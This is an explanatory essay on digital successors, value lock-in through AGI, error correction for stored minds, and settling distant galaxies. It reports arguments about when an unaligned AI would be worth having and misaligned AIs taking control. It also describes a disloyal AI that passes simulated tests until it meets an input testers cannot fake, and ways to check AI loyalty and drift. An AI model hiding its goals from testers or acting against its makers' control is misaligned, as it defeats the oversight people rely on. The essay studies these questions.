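| People on planets, against emulations using all the starlight | 10^23 | 10^-23 |
| People in space habitats, against the same emulations | 10^15 | 10^-15 |
| Equal power for both, and 20 watts per digital person | 10^6 | 10^-6 |

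At a probability of 10^-20, the digital future wins only in the top row.

Even there, the calculation doesn't favour replacement. Giving one star in ten an inhabited planet would reduce the digital total by about one part in 20 billion, or 5 × 10^47 lives. If the probability that digital lives matter is 10^-20, that is an expected loss of 5 × 10^27 lives, against a gain of 10^35 biological ones. Someone who believed the numbers should build the computers and keep the planets. Strict maximisers would divert the planets' light to the computers only if the chance that digital lives matter exceeded about 2 × 10^-13.

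Few people would base a decision on a probability of 10^-20, and with good reason, because nobody can tell 10^-20 from 10^-30, and at 10^-30 the digital future has an expected value of only 10^28 lives, less than the alternative. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the philosophers' term "fanaticism" for being willing to give up a guarantee of something extremely good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too, since any rule that ignores small enough probabilities must draw an arbitrary line. But many researchers think the chance that some digital minds could matter is a few per cent or much more, and at those odds one can accept the argument from numbers without fanaticism.

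The expected-value argument depends on the digital lives being good. If there were a 2 × 10^-20 chance that they would be happy and a 3 × 10^-20 chance that they would be equally miserable, the expected value would be minus 10^38 lives. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should weigh 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With a weight of 4, a civilisation would be bad overall if more than a fifth of its members suffered as intensely as the others were happy. With a weight of 10, the threshold would be one in eleven.

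The calculation also assumes that the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Many people think we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people, and on that view nobody is worse off if the 10^58 lives never begin. Critical-level views count a life as good only if its total wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If the threshold were 10 units, a digital worker that ran happily for an afternoon and gained one unit would count as minus nine, and adding more such workers would make the future worse. On views that value average wellbeing, the number of lives does not itself matter.

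### When an unaligned AI would be worth having

Successors' aims would matter even if their lives were excellent, because the successors would decide what happened to all the other galaxies. In 2018, Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI (one that isn't trying to do what its makers want) would be morally valuable. He distinguished an AI that deserves moral concern from one whose choices would make the universe good. People could owe kindness to a conscious AI that it would be foolish to put in charge.

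Christiano thinks people trust AI successors partly because they picture them as children. He considers a corporation an equally accurate comparison, and few people would be glad to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the galaxies in pursuit of profit. He also worries that companies will train AIs to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who questions the AIs' aims looks like a moral monster.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor must produce more than 90% of the value that an aligned AI would. He guessed that unaligned AI would on average recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but said that further thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

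Christiano's example of an unaligned AI that might be a good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth. If its members came from roughly the same range of possible civilisations as we did, he sees no strong reason to expect worse values from them than from us. If every civilisation near extinction handed its world to a simulated one, after testing whether the newcomers would do the same for others, the civilisations willing to cooperate would in effect swap homes. Each might prefer that to a 10% risk of dying out. Christiano admits that the plan is wildly impractical, but he uses it to show that an unaligned AI isn't necessarily worthless. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

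In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett compares unaligned AIs with actual humans instead of ideal ones. He thinks many people dismiss unaligned AI because they imagine a "paperclip maximiser", a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Few humans try to maximise total wellbeing either, so a utilitarian cannot assume that human control would produce much more of it. Even if AIs had only a 70% chance of being conscious, that might be offset by the possibility that they would be more conscious than humans or more committed to utilitarian aims.

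This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats human control as good by definition, but it does less to show that AIs would choose well. An AI trained on human writing will probably understand kindness, but it could do so without being kind, as a successful con artist does. The comparison could also be wrong about humans, since people with far more knowledge and wealth might change their minds about what to do with a galaxy.

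### How far most futures might fall short

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still miss most of the value it could have achieved. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. As a test case, they imagine a future with 100 billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war, little animal suffering and a restored Earth. On some moral views, this future would lose almost all achievable value because it left other galaxies empty.

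A future with digital minds could go wrong in several further ways. If the law treats them as property, they may live much worse lives than they could have. If it gives them full voting rights, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Settlers could also waste most of the universe by being wrong about what makes a life good. If they believed that only pleasant experience matters, they might fill space with blissful machines that have no friends and learn nothing, which would be a mistake if knowledge and friendship matter in their own right. Giving everyone rich and difficult lives would be the mistake if only pleasure matters.

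Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several factors, so one low factor can make the whole product low. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that. The model leaves out deliberate, coordinated efforts to reach the best outcome, which they discuss in another essay.

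The model is only an illustration, and its low average depends largely on the assumption that the factors are independent. A wise civilisation would probably do well on several factors at once. If all five scores always matched, the average would rise from 1/32 to 1/6. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, though it is easy to imagine one full of suffering. If the model allowed negative values, a larger civilisation could be worse than a smaller one.

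MacAskill uses rough numbers to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the future if humanity survives. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best one. Removing every risk of catastrophe would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 72%. He says these figures are close to his own views, but concedes that improving the long-term future may be much harder than preventing a near-term disaster.

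If he is right, the standard a digital successor must meet is lower than Christiano's 90% suggests. An aligned AI that served ordinary human wishes might achieve only a tenth of what was possible, and a successor with quite modest values could match it. Either future could still be a wonderful place to live. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, since our own world without its pain and harm might be worth no more. MacAskill would therefore aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society at little risk of catastrophe, in which many moral views can flourish and people make the largest decisions after careful thought. He would not commit anyone now to a particular ideal, human or digital.

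## How digital successors could fix values for the long term

MacAskill's viatopia depends on keeping the largest decisions about the future open, and digital successors might be able to settle them. A mind that doesn't age and can be copied exactly could keep the same values far longer than any human government has lasted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) gives the most detailed argument that values could be fixed for the long term. They posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is the full version. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that people with AGI could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how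 likely anyone is to do this, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its own founders could never revise.

In their terms, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when there is notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors who might have adopted many different values settle on a narrow range and become very unlikely to adopt any others. Change need not be impossible, since a ruler who could change course but never will has settled the future as firmly as one who cannot. Ord's earlier definition, in *The Precipice*, required change to be almost impossible, but it is hard to say what an AI "could" change if its makers designed it never to want to.

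### Why human institutions change

When rulers die, their successors often want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true if most dictators fall long before old age, while the few very secure regimes change course mainly when a leader dies. Digital minds do not age, and a backup could replace one destroyed by an accident or an assassin.

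Values also change between generations, because children do not think exactly as their parents did. An exact copy of a digital mind starts with the original's values, and people who understood minds well enough could choose the values of any new mind they designed.

Some revolts succeed because soldiers and police change sides or stand aside, which loyal machines in those jobs would not do. Others succeed because the rebels defeat the soldiers and police, and a large enough number of loyal machines would rule that out too.

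Foreigners also end regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies overthrew it. Caplan argues that foreigners weakened Soviet communism just by being visibly richer and happier, which made party members lose faith in it. A digital government would be as exposed to powerful neighbours as a human one. This source of change would disappear only if one power dominated everywhere, or if defence became much easier than attack.

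New technology changes which values are useful and how ideas spread. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop when a civilisation reached technological maturity, having made every major invention, or earlier if its rulers banned research. Digital minds matter here mainly because they could complete the research sooner.

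### Storing a mind instead of a text

The Bible doesn't show what its writers would have thought about brain emulation, because writing preserves too little of a person's thinking to show how they would judge a new case. The first step in the argument is therefore to store whole minds. A group could keep emulations of its founders, who would remember why they chose each rule. It could also keep a designed AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders and held a large archive of their opinions. MacAskill's short Forethought piece, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the American constitution.

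The stored values could be almost anything. Finnveden and colleagues mention democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and whatever some group of people would have wanted.

An emulation would already have its founder's values in full detail, but it would also have the founder's self-interest. Two copies of one person would each want their own comfort and status, so they could come into conflict. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Stalin had many of his old colleagues shot, so his copies might soon have come to distrust one another. Finnveden and colleagues expect designed AIs to give their makers more control than emulations would, but only if the makers can align them.

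### How redundancy protects the record

Computers make occasional errors, and over a billion years even very rare ones add up. The simplest protection is to store each bit several times. Suppose a computer keeps N copies of every bit, where N is odd, and once a day resets them all to whatever the majority shows. If each copy has a probability p of flipping in a day, the majority will be wrong by the end of the day with a probability of about

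C(N, k) × p^k, where k = (N + 1)/2

and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N.

On the forum, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data safe for a billion years. Finnveden answered with this scheme. He set p at 1.5 × 10^-11, based on a reported error rate for ordinary computer memory. A petabyte is ten times the 100 terabytes that might record one brain's connections. It is 8 × 10^15 bits, and a billion years is 3.65 × 10^11 days.

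| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that would corrupt it | Expected errors in the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About half of all the bits |
| 3 | 2 | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 × 10^-15 |

With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years intact. Over a trillion years, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 10% with five copies and about 5 in a trillion with seven. Frequent repair is just as important. If the computer compared its five copies monthly instead of daily, the chance of an error in a billion years would rise from 0.01% to about 9%.

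Larger accidents, such as earthquakes, could destroy every copy in one building, so Finnveden adds backups at five sites. He assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, or about one loss every three years, and that the other sites replace the lost data within a day. The data would be lost permanently only if all five sites failed on the same day, and the chance of avoiding that for a billion years is about 99.96%. Together, the two precautions mean that storing one petabyte of data requires 25 petabytes of storage.

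Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96% of its storage this way would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need such protection only for a few crucial files, perhaps the minds of its main decision-makers. He added that rivals who skipped the precautions could lose out too, because random errors might split them into quarrelling factions.

The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. If an event that destroyed all five at once happened on average every 100 million years, the record would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Keeping copies in several star systems would reduce this danger. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply power and new hardware. Finnveden says that a drive left alone for a billion years is a different problem, because error correction cannot help once the whole drive has lost its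 magnetism. A probe travelling between galaxies would be closer to that case.

Redundancy can protect calculations as well as stored data. Von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by doing each step several times and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a very long calculation needs little more hardware per step than a long one.

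### What an intact record leaves open

Suppose the founders of a settlement store the rule that every person has one vote, and centuries later a citizen makes a thousand copies of herself. The stored rule is unchanged, but it does not settle how many votes the copies should have, a question Shulman and Bostrom raise. A founder whose mind was also stored could decide, but would first have to learn what copying is and how the copies live, and learning this could change the founder's views.

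Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program that learns can run without error and still end up with different goals. For example, if its goal refers to "persons" and its concept of a person changes, its goal changes too. This is called value drift, a change in a mind's goals that its earlier self did not intend.

Finnveden and colleagues propose to control value drift by restarting unaltered copies of the original judges. When a hard case arises, the institution starts up a copy and tells it only what it needs to know. Because any summary of the facts could be slanted, the institution gives several copies the evidence and arguments in different orders and lets them discuss the case. If their rulings depend on the order, something other than the founders' values has influenced the result. Less-informed copies also check better-informed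 ones. If a fair summary of a better-informed copy's new reasoning would appal the original judge, the institution treats the change as drift.

Everyday workers can be reset to a tested state whenever a job does not require long experience. Those who need experience, such as researchers, would work under supervisors who see less of the material and so are less likely to be changed by it. An institution could also put the same question to many AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority of 11 would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, but 11 votes would be no better than one if the same persuasive but mistaken argument misled them all.

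These checks cannot distinguish drift from moral progress. Someone who grew up defending slavery and later came to oppose it would fail a loyalty test set by their younger self. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their methods would block changes that come from reflection, and hope most institutions would want to allow such changes. A sufficiently frightened institution could go further and keep its AIs away from any argument that unsettles them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or stop technological development as well, so that new cases never arose.

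The restarts raise an ethical problem if the judge is conscious, because the institution then wakes a person for each hard case and afterward shuts that person down or erases what they have learned. Finnveden and colleagues say this would be seriously wrong to do to human minds, but they think it may be possible to design AIs that it would not harm. They discuss the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous people could use them.

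### Loyal machines and weak rivals

An institution also has to know that the AIs carrying out its decisions are loyal. It could put copies of an AI through thousands of simulated crises and watch what they do. But a disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something that testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues would place AIs under supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appeared, and would try to read their goals directly from their internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote a lot of resources to the problem could eventually build AIs transparent enough for this.

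The last step is to stop anyone else from overthrowing the institution. The argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It would have to prevent others from gathering enough weapons to threaten it and from leaving to build a rival elsewhere. If some ideas could corrupt its AIs, it might have to suppress those ideas too.

Constant surveillance would be possible but expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably did at least as much computation as a brain. Using that many chips to watch each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues expect prices to fall and wealth to grow, and doubt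 that so much surveillance would be necessary.

They consider their arguments about storage and protection from disruption solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. Settlers would find that harder because they would need to keep learning, which might cause drift. Hein and Baxter argued that a probe that could not learn would be almost useless in unfamiliar surroundings. Settlers could avoid much of this learning only if they finished inventing before they left and found nothing very surprising on arrival.

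Hanson raises another limit in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He argues that lasting lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over everywhere. He thinks only an AI that improves itself fast enough to overtake everyone would come close, and he doubts this will happen. Even then, he expects competition from expanding aliens in about a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still count a billion years of fixed values as lock-in, since their threshold is millions of years. Hanson's point that one power must take over is harder to answer, because their strongest argument does begin with a dominant power.

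### Questions from the forum

Jim Buhler, a commenter, asked what would follow if an AI's values were separate from the rest of its thinking, like a file that it reads but never edits. Finnveden agreed that the problem of drift would then mostly disappear, since protecting the file would protect the values. He had mainly been imagining AIs more like humans, whose values seem to be spread through many habits and intuitions. Nobody knows which kind future AIs will be, so the system of restarts and supervisors is a precaution in case their values can't be separated in this way.

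Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objected that copies could share a mistake. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then finds an argument that a new design of pleasure-producing matter would be twice as efficient as the old one. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw that all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new design maximises something other than pleasure. Restarted judges would have the same flaw, so they would approve the design. Locking in the old design instead of the general goal would not be safe either, because the old design might have been poor from the start.

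Finnveden largely agreed. He thought a competent and open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably reach correct answers, at least where correctness is well defined. He said a civilisation could avoid the risk entirely by giving nearly all its AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics, but he called this a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could separate technological work from ethics so neatly, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

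Riedel told Dai that the paper argued mostly for technical feasibility, and Dai answered that this might be the wrong thing to measure. If the only way to fix a civilisation's values wasted 99% of what it could have achieved, that loss would matter more than whether the method was feasible. Dai allowed that this criticism might be unfair to the paper, but the size of the loss would affect who used these methods. A dictator who mainly wants to stay in power might accept a loss of 99%, while someone who wants the best possible future would not.

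The philosopher Michael Plant saw a conflict between the argument that AI could lock in values and the common warning that people may never learn to align AI. Finnveden answered that even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, thinks it is possible in principle and expects people to fail because they will have too little time and too few chances to correct mistakes. The full paper adds that lock-in needs only an easier form of alignment. Human-level AIs would be enough, their values could differ slightly from their makers', and they would not have to compete with unaligned AIs, because a dominant institution would have banned those.

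Only an institution that already dominates has this last advantage, and it might need reliable AIs to become dominant. If alignment fails, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AIs to rule, with no return to ordinary human politics. Those AIs could use the same storage and error correction, but they would face their own alignment problem whenever they built a successor.

Careful reflection might also lead institutions with different starting values to the same conclusions. This could happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. It could also happen if agents far apart in a very large universe each have reason to act on a compromise between all their values. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, in that case, institutions could keep widely different values only by avoiding some philosophical questions. But the people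 with the worst values would have the most reason to avoid those questions.

### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will fade over time. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it might easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is expected to be.

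He first argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If no other species on Earth did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and someone who thinks that matters is already predicting the value of different civilisations.

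MacAskill builds on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman but relies less on a single dominant power. Two rival countries could jointly design an AI to enforce a treaty and give it authority over both armies, provided that each could inspect the AI's actual goals. If defence were much easier than attack, many separate powers could last indefinitely. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose unshakeable faith, and others might give in to social pressure and make themselves unable to entertain ideas their community considered unthinkable.

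A government would not need the full technology at the start. MacAskill describes one that is very likely to last ten years and uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such periods would add up to more than 10 million years, but if each had a 90% chance of going to plan, the government would have only a 12% chance of getting through all of them. If the chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved with every period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument therefore works only if rulers become more secure faster than new threats accumulate.

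MacAskill thinks this is likely enough to matter. He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgment rather than the result of a model. In support, he argues that people in power have usually tried to keep it, and that longer lives would give them a selfish reason to try harder.

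*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that MacAskill makes a strong case for lasting effects, but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Immortal rulers, for instance, might never change, or they might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than anyone who dies at 80. The criticism is right about immortality but too sweeping, because MacAskill does give reasons to expect a global dictatorship to be bad. People who seize absolute power tend to be unusually cruel, and they would no longer have to defend their views to anyone.

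The same critic suggests mechanisms that MacAskill leaves out. Rulers could control what information people ever see. Each generation could also make small changes to the next, always in the same direction, until their descendants were unrecognisable. The first few changes could determine the rest, even though no generation would have fixed any values.

A reader of MacAskill's shorter piece asked whether natural selection would return if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another. It could, as in Hanson's model of competing settlers. Perfect copying would protect an institution's values only while the institution survived, so a world of many powers would be stable only if their defences held.

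### Fixing a goal or fixing a procedure

A civilisation could fix a goal, such as spreading one religion, or a procedure for choosing and revising its goals, such as free elections or open debate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse. Such an institution would use many of the same tools as one built to fix a goal, since an AI that could stop anyone from abolishing a dictatorship could also protect elections.

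Germany has tried both a constitution that was fully open to amendment and one that is partly fixed. In 1933 the Reichstag, under heavy intimidation and with the Communist deputies shut out, used the Weimar constitution's amendment rules to hand its powers to Hitler's government. The constitution of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity or democracy, but allows almost everything else to be changed. If a society has no fixed rules, whoever first gains enough power can impose permanent ones, so some stability may be necessary to keep the future open.

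Error correction preserves any file and a loyal AI pursues whatever goal it has, so both tools work equally well for good and bad institutions. If people lock in a goal and later discover that it was wrong, they have no accepted way to change it. Locking in a decision procedure instead at least gives them a chance to notice a mistake and try again, though it cannot guarantee that they will, since voters can be wrong for a long time.

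Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees that digital minds could preserve values almost perfectly, so it looks for ways to end bad lock-ins. It suggests adding random noise to an AI's parameters, limiting its lifespan, or forcing it to restart regularly. Noise would probably make the AI worse at everything, including its useful work, and an AI able to redesign itself could remove any of these limits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose restarts for the opposite purpose, to keep values fixed. A restart might loosen an AI ruler's hold on power, but it would bring back the original values, so it would restore a choice only if somebody else could take over while the ruler was off.

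Even a perfect record of the rules would not stop one group from controlling the results of a fixed procedure. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, so whoever designed the voters could win every honest election for a million years. To leave the future open, the founders would also have to protect how new minds form their opinions, perhaps by forbidding anyone to design a citizen who could not change sides.

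## Why launch may be irreversible, and when to launch

Founders who want to protect the settlers' freedom to change their minds would have to build that protection into the payload, because news from most of the galaxies that fast probes settle could never reach home. Olson derives this limit from the same cosmic horizon that bounds the accessible universe.

### Where contact with home ends

Let R be the radius of the affectable universe, about 16.5 billion light years. Olson treats it as a budget, in which anything that takes time uses up the distance light could have covered meanwhile. A probe that travels a distance d at a fraction v of light speed uses d/v, and each signal across the same distance uses d. If the new settlement reports home, home replies, and so on for n signals in all, the mission fits the budget only when

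d/v + nd ≤ R

The farthest settlement that can manage this lies at vR/(1 + vn), while the probes themselves eventually get to vR. The ratio of these distances, cubed, is the share of the final volume that can exchange n signals with home:

share = 1/(1 + vn)³

The table shows how many settlements could send home a single report (n = 1), using Ord's rounded total of 20 billion galaxies.

| Speed of settlement | Galaxies the probes reach | Galaxies that can report home | Share |
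|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of light | 160 million | 93 million | 58% |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 740 million | 30% |
| Light speed (the limit) | 20 billion | 2.5 billion | 12.5% |

The share falls below half when (1 + v)³ exceeds 2, at about 26% of light speed. It falls because faster probes reach a much larger number of galaxies from which no report can ever arrive. Every galaxy that could report home with slower probes can still do so with faster ones, and 27 times as many can report home in the bottom row as in the top one. If a settlement must also be able to receive an answer to its report, the share at light speed drops below 4%.

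Even fairly near galaxies outside the Local Group could exchange only a limited number of messages with the Milky Way. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and NGC 300, 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals before expansion permanently cut off contact. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the total is around 70, or 35 in each direction. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so its members could stay in touch indefinitely. The limits on contact with more distant galaxies would disappear if dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating.

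### What settlers must take with them

Settlers could still receive messages from Earth when they are too far away to reply. If probes travelled at half the speed of light, a message sent from Earth at any time in the next 12 billion years could reach nearly every galaxy they settled. MacAskill mentions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that small spacecraft could carry an AGI and robots, which would build an array of radio telescopes and listen for further instructions. A civilisation could then claim galaxies before deciding what to do with them.

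Sending the probes instructions after launch would make launch less final, but only if they still wanted to obey. They would need a way to tell real instructions from forgeries, and a rule for what to do if a civil war at home produced contradictory orders. In most galaxies, nobody at home could check whether they had complied. The plan would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the transmitter, who might have nothing in common with the people who planned the launch. The probes would therefore need to carry some values, even if these only determined whom they believed.

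Calling a probe back would be no easier. A signal sent a century after launch would take another century to catch a probe travelling at half the speed of light, but 9,900 years to catch one travelling at 99%. The probe has only enough fuel to stop, so it could not return, and the most it could do in response is build nothing when it arrives.

### Why anyone would settle beyond signalling range

Olson applies his limit to a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. The AI might still gather resources from other galaxies to compute how to improve its home and to build stronger fortifications around it. Olson points out that a galaxy from which no signal can reach home contributes nothing to either project. Up to seven-eighths of the volume the AI could settle would therefore be worthless to it.

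Defence gives the AI no reason to go farther. By the time its probes arrived at a galaxy beyond signalling range, nothing leaving that galaxy could reach the home planet, so an enemy there would already be harmless. If the AI wanted fuel or raw materials rather than information, it would have to stop even sooner, because a return cargo that travels no faster than the outward probe uses at least another d/v of the budget. At any probe speed, this limits useful settlement to half the radius the probes could reach, or an eighth of the volume.

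Expansion could still continue for other reasons. If the inhabitants of each settled galaxy want the empty galaxies nearby, the frontier keeps moving, even if, as Olson notes, their values drift along the way. A civilisation might also send settlers for the settlers' own sake. Olson compares them to great-great-grandchildren, whom people never expect to meet but still hope will live well. The comparison gives a good reason to care about distant settlers, but it understates the responsibility of sending them. The sender of a probe may choose the founding mind of an entire galaxy, whereas ancestors influence their descendants through intermediate generations who can change course.

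### One set of values or many

Launch could lock in who controls most of the accessible universe. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their owners could keep them indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, whoever had the most power when settlement began would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade stars or give them away, but the initial distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

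If a single government launched to every galaxy, it could spread one constitution or one religion everywhere and rely on error correction to preserve it. If many groups launched, cosmic expansion could make their differences permanent by carrying them too far apart to conquer, persuade or trade with each other. For example, two groups that left Earth in opposite directions at half the speed of light would lose all contact once each was about 4 billion light years from home.

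Having many founders spreads the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose each founding group has a 1% chance of turning out cruel. If one group takes everything, there is a 1% chance that cruelty reaches every galaxy. If a hundred independent groups split the galaxies equally, there is a 63% chance that at least one group is cruel, but almost no chance that most of them are. The expected share of galaxies held by cruel groups is 1% in both cases. Someone who mainly fears a universal tyranny should prefer a hundred groups. But distance would stop the kinder groups from stepping in, so someone who thinks that even one galaxy of torture would be intolerable may prefer a single founder, or no launch until the risk of cruelty is much lower.

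### Escape and police probes

A civilisation with no wish to settle other galaxies might launch to stop somebody else from settling them. Armstrong and Sandberg first consider people who want to escape from a dominant group, either because they are criminals or because the group oppresses them. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe has kinetic energy equal to about four-fifths of the energy humanity now uses in a year. Escapees who owned only a billionth of a Dyson swarm could power one such launch every two hours, if they also had a launcher.

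Armstrong and Sandberg describe two escape plans. A group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that by the time the authorities knew which way it had gone, they could never catch up. Armstrong and Sandberg think this would work best in a civilisation that already occupied several star systems. Or the group could send many probes in every direction at once, so that the authorities could not catch them all.

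A pursuer has to know where the fugitives are going and travel faster than they do. If they travel at 99% of light speed and have a century's lead, a pursuer at 99.9% catches them after 11,000 years, but at equal speeds it never catches up. An authority that wants to prevent every escape and keep the galaxies empty would therefore do best to arrive first. Armstrong and Sandberg say it would have to send "police probes" to most of the universe, where they could wait unobtrusively, perhaps for ever, and stop anyone from building.

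The same reasoning applies between civilisations. Each might be happy to leave the universe alone but fear that another would take it, and a launch that one considers defensive would look like an attack to the others. Because launching takes so few resources, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that each civilisation reduces its own risk by taking the universe first.

That conclusion gives too little weight to the danger from the police probes themselves. They would have to overpower any settler they met and keep the same aims for billions of years, mostly in places from which no report of a fault could ever reach home. If their designers made a mistake about what to forbid, the mistake would apply almost everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that escapees would take a large part of the universe, so an authority might do better to let a few go.

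### Pursuit, defence and prior occupation

The group that launches first won't necessarily arrive first. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 99.9% of light speed gets there nearly 23,000 years before one that leaves at the same time at 99%. On the way to Proxima Centauri, the same difference in speed saves only two weeks. A head start therefore matters less the farther away the destination is, because a faster probe can leave later and still arrive first.

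Arriving first is most valuable if settlers can hold what they find. In a talk recorded in March 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each of which uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker's lasers would strike without warning, but they would be aimed using old information. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars, because they move predictably, but could not predict where to aim at habitats that change course at random.

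An attacker could instead fire projectiles that steer towards their targets. At 90% of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive up to 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender time to find it. The defender then only needs to blind the projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would be even easier to spot, because it has to brake by firing its exhaust towards the defender. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

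*Is Space Warfare Really Defense-Dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, claims to find an error of ten orders of magnitude in the optics but says the main conclusion may survive. Lasers do spread more over such distances than the talk suggests. To focus near-infrared light on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in Andromeda, the transmitter would have to be roughly 100 million kilometres wide, nearly the width of a whole swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. All the transmitter's parts would have to work as a single instrument. If anything, this correction helps the defender.

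Commenters on the forum copy of Wiblin's talk raise the better objection that the two sides may not be equal. A civilisation with far more industry could send more projectiles than its enemy could deflect. Another commenter doubts that anyone today can list the weapons of a mature civilisation, citing early aircraft designers who expected planes to be as stable as boats.

New settlements are also much weaker than the galaxies in Wiblin's example. At Armstrong and Sandberg's pace, settlers need about 31 years to build a swarm, and a rival who arrived during that time might defeat them. Filling a galaxy takes far longer. Andromeda is more than 150,000 light years across, so settlers who started at one edge and spread at half the speed of light would need over 300,000 years to reach the other. A second group that landed a thousand years later could still claim most of the stars. If several groups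 launched from the solar system within a few centuries of each other at similar speeds, they would probably divide each galaxy between them.

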